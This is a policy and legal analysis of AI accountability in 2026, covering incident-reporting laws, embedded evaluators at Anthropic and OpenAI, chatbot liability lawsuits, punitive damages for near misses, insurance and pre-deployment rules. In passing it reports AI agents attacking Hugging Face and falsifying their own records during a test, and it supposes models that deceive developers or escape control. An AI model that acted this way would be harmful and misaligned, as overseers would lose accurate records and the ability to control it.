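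The August 2026 report came closer to the Drinker case because its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR, which had read both, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

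Unlike U.S. Radium's forgery, Anthropic's public statement matched the company's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out the uncertainty around that estimate. Readers learned of the uncertainty about three months later, in November, because someone outside the company had both versions and was free to point out the difference.

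### Duties to report incidents

A law can require a company to report an incident it would rather keep quiet. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

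Under this narrow definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified some of their own records during a test of hacking, not of deception, so OpenAI arguably had to report the incident, though a company's lawyer could reasonably argue that it did not.

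The deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's July announcement, which came a day after the company identified its agents. An earlier report, on what its staff saw in late May, might have helped much more. If the law had clearly covered those observations and someone at OpenAI had recognized their importance, the state would have heard about them by mid-June, almost a month before the attack.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious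 cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how these rules apply to a research model that a company never puts on the European market.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

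SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a large developer redacts the safety documents it must publish, it has to describe the redactions as far as confidentiality permits and keep the full text for five years. These provisions address the kind of deception U.S. Radium practiced. The second would preserve the original for investigators, but the state would still need a reason to ask for it. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a slow poisoning like that of the dial painters would not qualify.

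Even an accurate report may not reach the public. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can tell the state which document to ask for. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

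The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Cecil Drinker would not have qualified, because he was an outside investigator, and neither would a secretary who retyped his report. California's general whistleblower law would help the secretary, since it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The broader European rules include contractors and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

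If someone at U.S. Radium had known the altered report was false and been willing to risk a career, whistleblower laws might well have helped them expose it sooner. Legal protection lowers that risk but cannot remove it, because an employee who wins an unfair dismissal case may still struggle to find work in an industry with only a few large employers.

Some AI workers already criticize their employers openly. City AM reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". But a resignation statement is another general warning, much less useful to an investigator than logs and test results. An employee who takes those may be breaching a confidentiality agreement.

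### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic went first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have "employee-like access" and would publish their results. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

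In September, Altman had promised the same level of access at OpenAI, but the program that followed was narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program does not keep Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive.

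Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
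| METR and Redwood on the July attack | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | OpenAI first offered two days, later extended to six |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did | METR publishes without a company veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed areas over four months | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request a delay |
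| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

A developer with the right to redact an outside assessment can withhold much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because they could follow a detailed account of how AI speeds up research. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much was removed for each purpose.

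METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Under the same terms, Drinker could have told the public that the dial painters were ill and that U.S. Radium had made him remove the blood counts. Roeder could then hardly have claimed that the report cleared the company. This channel would have been the most likely to defeat the forgery, because Drinker knew the original findings and would have had a clear right to publish them.

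METR's assessments depend on access that only the companies can give. METR does not take payment from the companies for this work, which makes it more independent than Robert Kehoe's laboratory was. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI for the July inquiry, a small amount beside the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it raised in six months of 2026. But no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to renew its access, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could choose another evaluator next year.

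Anyone with an electroscope could check Harrison Martland's readings, but other scientists cannot repeat METR's work on Anthropic because it depends on documents that few outsiders are allowed to see. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be more valuable.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in the report. In a reply dated December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic might have to disclose the material in a lawsuit, because discovery can extend to confidential documents.

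## What liability can and cannot do for AI harms

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal files and pay for the harm it has caused. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks this liability makes government approval of AI models unnecessary. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

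Liability works best when a product injures an identifiable person, such as a teenager whose parents have the chat logs. It is much less suited to the catastrophes that AI companies warn about, because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.

### What a claimant must prove

Someone who blames an AI model for an injury can bring several kinds of claim in American courts, and most plaintiffs combine them.

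| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | The model is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the injury | Damages |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The developer gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew of or should have known of, and a warning would have made a difference | Damages |
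| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care, was careless, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Damages |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with something the whole public shares, such as safety; a private claimant also needs a special injury | An order to stop the nuisance or pay for removing it |
| Unfair competition (California) | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, and cost the claimant money or property | A court order or the return of money, but no damages |

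California, where many of the cases are pending, has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. It fails the second if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

A claimant can strengthen the case by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, did this when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but not when they talked about harming themselves (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, the company could probably have added the safeguard cheaply.

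OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the company's formal answer cited his earlier problems and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted. Many things can contribute to a suicide, so causation will be difficult to prove in most of these cases. But both sides can at least read what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas Clarence Borel, the insulation worker, could not show whose asbestos fibers were in his lungs.

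Negligence claims have the advantage that they do not depend on whether a model is a product. However, it is hard to show what a careful developer would have done, because there are few settled standards to compare a company with, and its methods may have changed by the time of the trial.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms sued its publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1991. The judges distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which other courts had treated as a product because a pilot uses it as a tool, much like a compass. A chatbot is somewhat like both, because it conveys ideas and people also use it as a tool.

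The best-known ruling on chatbots came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI argued that its app was software, not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, let the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

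Under this approach, a company could face strict liability for failing to check a user's age, but not for an opinion that one of its characters expressed. Many claims will fall between these examples, because a chatbot's design largely determines what it writes.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats the decision as part of a trend, since judges in social media cases have also looked at how software functions. Goldman, however, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The ruling came before any trial, when Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it does not bind other judges. OpenAI still maintains that ChatGPT is not a product, and it argued this in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not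 Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Free speech may be the strongest defense. Calvert argues that if the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, most injury claims would fail unless the words met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes her analysis as cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The objection has some force because people use chatbots to receive information and ideas. But a rule that protected everything a chatbot wrote would also protect a fatal error in a drug dose.

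Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a separate defense, protects websites from liability for material that somebody else provided, which is why a social network is usually not liable for a user's post. A chatbot's developer has a much weaker claim because its own model composes the answer. The law does not protect a company that helped to create the harmful content, though the developer could argue that the model draws on other people's writing. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defense for chatbots. VandeHei and Allen write more cautiously that AI companies "likely" can't rely on it. Garcia's case did not test this defense, because Character.AI relied on free speech instead.

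### The revised EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It makes a developer liable, without proof of carelessness, if a defect causes death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm, or damages private property or data.

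The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

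Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. No claim can start more than 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Even the longer period would exclude most people with mesothelioma, which takes about 40 years on average to develop.

The directive also leaves out many harms from AI. A job applicant cannot use it to claim for discrimination by a hiring program, nor can a company use it to claim for an AI agent's attack on its servers. The directive covers only products that reach the market after December 9, so older models remain under the previous rules. Most countries are likely to let a developer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that had published a warning about the same defect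 would find that hard to prove.

### The cases against OpenAI

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits, including the Raine case, that blame ChatGPT for suicides and other mental health harms (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The plaintiffs can now share the cost of discovery, much as asbestos lawyers reused documents and expert witnesses. Trials are probably some way off, because in August another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

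Two of the lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a state case concerns her death and a federal case concerns his, and a judge allowed the federal case to continue in April. Both cases include a strict liability claim. The difference between the victims matters for the duty to warn, because a warning shown to a user cannot protect someone else whom the user harms.

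The Florida State University cases involve a deliberate crime by someone other than the defendant. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another person's crime does not automatically relieve a company of liability, but the plaintiffs will have to show that such violence was foreseeable and that ChatGPT's answers made a difference.

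Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, the first state to do so. Stan reports that the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product in its complaint and seeks to hold the company's head, Sam Altman, personally liable. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, but the company had other reasons to pause, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

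Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and of misleading people about its safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Consumer-protection law makes the states' task easier because they can seek penalties for deceptive claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Meta faced the same approach and had agreed shortly before to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

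These lawsuits have moved much faster than the asbestos cases, so delay will do little to reduce the value of any penalties. Raine's parents sued less than five months after his death.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A quick lawsuit is of limited use if the company has no money. Calvert reported in February 2026 that Character.AI, its two founders and Google were likely to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones. By June, Stan had written that Character.AI had settled. The settlements meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective.

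On October 12, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. The sale still needed court approval.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to apply to the bankruptcy court. If creditors owed $50 million shared the whole $32 million proportionally, they would get about 64 cents on the dollar. Injured people would probably get less, because lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy are paid first. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets also usually takes them free of old claims, so a new owner can keep running the chatbots without paying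 for past injuries. Radium Dial's former president got much the same result by opening a new firm near the old plant.

Claimants may do better against the other defendants. In the Garcia ruling, Conway refused to dismiss Google or the two founders. The Tech Justice Law Project, part of Garcia's legal team, considered this especially important for future cases. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to the company's shareholders before most of the families sued.

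The law Congress passed to create special trusts for future asbestos victims does not cover other products, so a Character.AI user who first links an injury to the app in 2028 may find no money left for compensation.

### Suing before the harm occurs

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, are trying to prevent harm instead of seeking payment for it. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court order barring the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

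The claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can stop a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- Building AI that improves itself
- Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- Releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
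- Releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- Releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they rely heavily on executives' own warnings.

Lawyers had expressed doubts about this kind of case in September, in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. One obstacle is the right to sue, because a private plaintiff under the California law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. The nonprofits may meet this requirement, since California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice. In federal court they would also face the rule against speculative injuries that defeated the firefighters in the asbestos case.

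They must also persuade a judge to order something as drastic as a halt. Courts usually issue such orders to prevent imminent harm, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 are much stronger evidence because they have already happened. But a judge who accepted that evidence could order better containment and monitoring, which would address those incidents without stopping development. A judge may also think a decision this consequential belongs to a legislature. Florida has a better chance with its request for outside safeguards because they are less drastic than a halt.

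AI companies also face a lawsuit for agreeing to be more careful. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that in September, users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

### The candor problem

Negligence and duty-to-warn claims depend partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and punitive damages usually require proof that a company knowingly disregarded a danger. A developer that publishes its concerns therefore makes it easier for future plaintiffs to prove their case. VandeHei and Allen write that candor is good for safety but very bad for a company facing lawsuits.

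Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and the developer would have a 40% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. Its expected payment is $1.6 million. Publishing a worrying test result would let customers take precautions and cut the chance of an accident to 3%, but the document would raise the chance of losing to 70%. The expected payment would then be $2.1 million. Publication would prevent $1 million in expected harm and cost the company half a million dollars. (The figures are invented.)

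A lawyer for Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own report on the July attack to argue that the warning signs in May made the attack foreseeable, and that the company's unused monitoring software was a simple precaution that would have stopped it.

The effect is easy to exaggerate, because keeping quiet does not destroy the evidence. Discovery can uncover an unpublished test result, and a jury would probably be harsher on a company that had hidden it. The letters that hurt asbestos companies most were those in which executives agreed to say little. General statements are also weak evidence in a specific case. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world does little to prove that OpenAI could foresee a particular suicide.

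Warnings and safeguards can help the defense too. VandeHei and Allen expect lawyers to argue that the companies spoke openly about the dangers and worked to protect users. OpenAI is already taking this approach in the Raine case by citing the chatbot's repeated referrals to crisis services. But a warning has to be specific enough to act on. The asbestos labels in *Borel* were not, and a warning that AI might be catastrophic gives users even less information they can act on.

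The greater danger is that companies will stop looking for problems. A company that never runs a test has no results to disclose or to hand over in a lawsuit, which is why DuPont postponed its study of PFOA until somebody sued. The duty to test in *Borel* partly removes this advantage of not testing. It works less well for AI, because a court may struggle to decide which of the many possible tests a careful developer would have run.

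Legislators could reduce the conflict by protecting incident reports. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, though not if they caused an accident or committed a crime. Hospitals can send reports of medical errors to approved safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those reports, although they can still get the patient's records. An AI law could keep a report to a safety agency out of a trial while leaving the underlying logs and test results open to discovery. If those were protected too, a company could hide damaging documents by attaching them to a report.

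Courts already apply a related rule to repairs. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective. California's rule covers negligence but not strict liability, so a company there may worry that fixing a chatbot will help people suing over the earlier version. Extending the rule to strict liability would be a modest change and would not exclude evidence of what the company knew before the accident.

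### Harm beyond any company's assets

A company with $500 billion in assets could pay for at most 5% of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster, even if every victim sued and won. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale, and making liability stricter cannot solve it. If the disaster killed most people or destroyed the legal system, no court would be left to award damages.

Causation would also be harder to prove than in the chatbot cases. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and the hospital may have left an old security flaw unrepaired. Each can blame the others. On a related question, a federal appeals court concluded in August 2026, according to Techdirt, that a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It is difficult to decide which person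 that is. A court could hold each company liable for the whole injury, as in *Borel*, but that would be harder to justify because the companies behind an AI agent may have done very different things.

After a biological attack, the victims would also have to show that the model gave the attacker something important that was not available in a library or from another model. The developer may hold the only logs, and there may be none if the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer.

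### Weil's proposal for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay for the harm it caused and for the risk of the larger harm, even if it had not acted maliciously. Weil would combine this with strict liability for dangerous AI development and compulsory insurance.

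An invented example shows how the amounts could work. A company with $500 billion in assets plans to release an agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company could pay only a twentieth of it, which leaves $95 million uncovered. The same fault has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident first. To make the company bear the uncovered risk, a court would set

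punitive damages = $95 million ÷ 10% = $950 million

The company can halve both risks by spending $30 million on better controls. This is worthwhile for society because the controls would prevent $51 million of the $102 million in total expected harm. Under ordinary liability, the company expects to pay only $7 million ($5 million for the disaster and $2 million for the accident), so the controls would save it $3.5 million and it would not buy them. With Weil's punitive damages, its expected payment rises to $102 million, so the controls would save it $51 million and it has good reason to buy them.

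This approach is attractive because it lets the company decide how to reduce the risk, and the company usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. It also imposes the penalty while the company can still pay.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of the disaster. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages in the example should be $9.5 billion, and if it were 1 in a million, they should be $95 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Weil could fairly answer that ordinary liability in effect values most of the risk at zero, which is almost certainly too low, but a jury would still have to choose between the experts' estimates.

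A company might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the disaster. If it spent $30 million on a filter that stopped half of the small accidents but did not affect the large one, it would save $48.5 million while preventing only $1 million of expected harm. To address this, Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on accidents that companies would prevent by the same measures that reduce catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, but courts would need to know which measures those are. A system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it could do serious damage, so courts might have no useful near miss to punish.

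American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards that are ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. The award in the example is 47.5 times the compensation and is based on harm to other people that has not happened yet. A legislature could authorize such awards, but it could not override those limits.

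Finally, Weil's proposal further discourages companies from being candid. A company facing a $950 million penalty for a near miss has a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim. The system would therefore have to require companies to report near misses and impose a larger penalty for concealing one.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is one remedy for companies that could not pay for the harm they cause, but it works only if insurers will provide the cover. Many have been moving to exclude AI risks instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage connected with generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering any use of AI. Some specialist firms do sell AI cover, but the amounts are small compared with the possible losses.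 The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

Insurers are particularly worried about many customers having losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million. But if every customer uses the same AI model and claims only arise from a fault that affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is still $100 million, but the insurer could go bankrupt in a single year.

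Weil's proposal would need a further change in the law, because California and New York generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Allowing such insurance need not weaken the punishment, because the insurer would pass the expected cost back to the company through its premium and would have a reason to demand better controls.

Nuclear power is a precedent for compulsory insurance against a very large accident. Each American reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators would contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total cover to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. But Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability at that total, which made the industry insurable by leaving the largest losses with the public. Weil wants AI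 companies to pay for losses of that kind in advance.

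## Which binding limits could apply before an AI model is deployed

No lawsuit could make up for the worst harms AI companies warn about, so those warnings are mainly an argument for rules that apply before a model is in use. By late 2026 the heads of several companies were asking for such rules while continuing to build the models, though they were not necessarily being insincere.

### Why a company may continue despite its own warnings

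A company that stops alone loses business to its rivals and removes only its own share of the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game theory problem in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion in profits. They get half each if both wait or both continue, but a company that continues alone gets $80 billion. Each company that continues also creates a risk of disaster that costs both of them $10 billion on average. The table gives A's result and then B's, in billions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

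| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A continues | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

A and B are each $20 billion better off continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and each ends up with $30 billion instead of $50 billion. This can happen even if both believe their own warnings. A would stop alone only if continuing added more than $30 billion to its own expected losses, because it would give up that much business by stopping. The table does not include harm to the public.

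Waiting would be the better choice for both companies if the penalty for continuing were more than $20 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for one violation, which would not change either company's choice. The companies could also agree to wait, but each would need a way to check that the other was waiting, and antitrust law discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without the government's support.

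The makers of leaded gasoline had a weaker excuse. Until the 1940s, Ethyl's patents kept rivals from selling tetraethyl lead as a cheap fuel additive, though they could sell other knock-free fuels. Ethyl stopped selling for about a year from May 1925 and still came to dominate the market. In 1940 the Supreme Court found that it had illegally used its patents to hold up the price of leaded gasoline, so it could probably have afforded to be more careful.

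AI companies have no such protection. By Amodei's estimate, the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The companies' reason for staying in the race

Amodei argued in the September essay that a company that refused to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

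Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward both safety and superintelligence. That is a poor trade-off if even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example without being in first place, which weakens the case for trying to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how fast everyone should go.

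The recruitment story is plausible for practices that cost little. It is less convincing for a long delay, because a rival that also delayed would lose some business. Amodei's claim that Anthropic reduces the overall risk is very hard to test, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without the company.

### What already binds in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest power. Since August 2026 it has been able to tell the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market, and to fine a developer that refuses. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm). The developer of such a model must test for these risks and reduce them, but doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the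 Commission's power resembles a product recall more than a drug license. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

American state laws are weaker. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model no later than its release, but the developer can meet this requirement even if the findings are alarming. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, negotiated with the governor, left out the ban.

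| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No power to block; large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No power to block |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| Senate draft | Not law | Would let the federal government block unsafe models |

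Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in the September 29 accord.

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. A bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would go further by overriding state laws and imposing a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

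The Senate's exchange could make people safer, because the states would give up reporting rules and the federal government would gain a blocking power that no state has. It would be a bad exchange if negotiators dropped the blocking power, as happened in New York, but kept the override of state rules.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards such a model must have. OpenAI's, for example, requires stronger safeguards before release if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. In principle, such a policy can stop a release, and it can also apply during training, which most laws do not cover.

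The company can also rewrite its own commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers could end up in the lead. Under the new version, it would delay development if it was ahead of other developers and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both changes fit the payoff table, since each company's promise now depends partly on what its competitors do.

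Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, because the early versions set thresholds for models that nobody had built, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. But each company makes the change itself, often when the old rule is about to become expensive to follow. DuPont loosened its guideline for public exposure to PFOA in much the same way.

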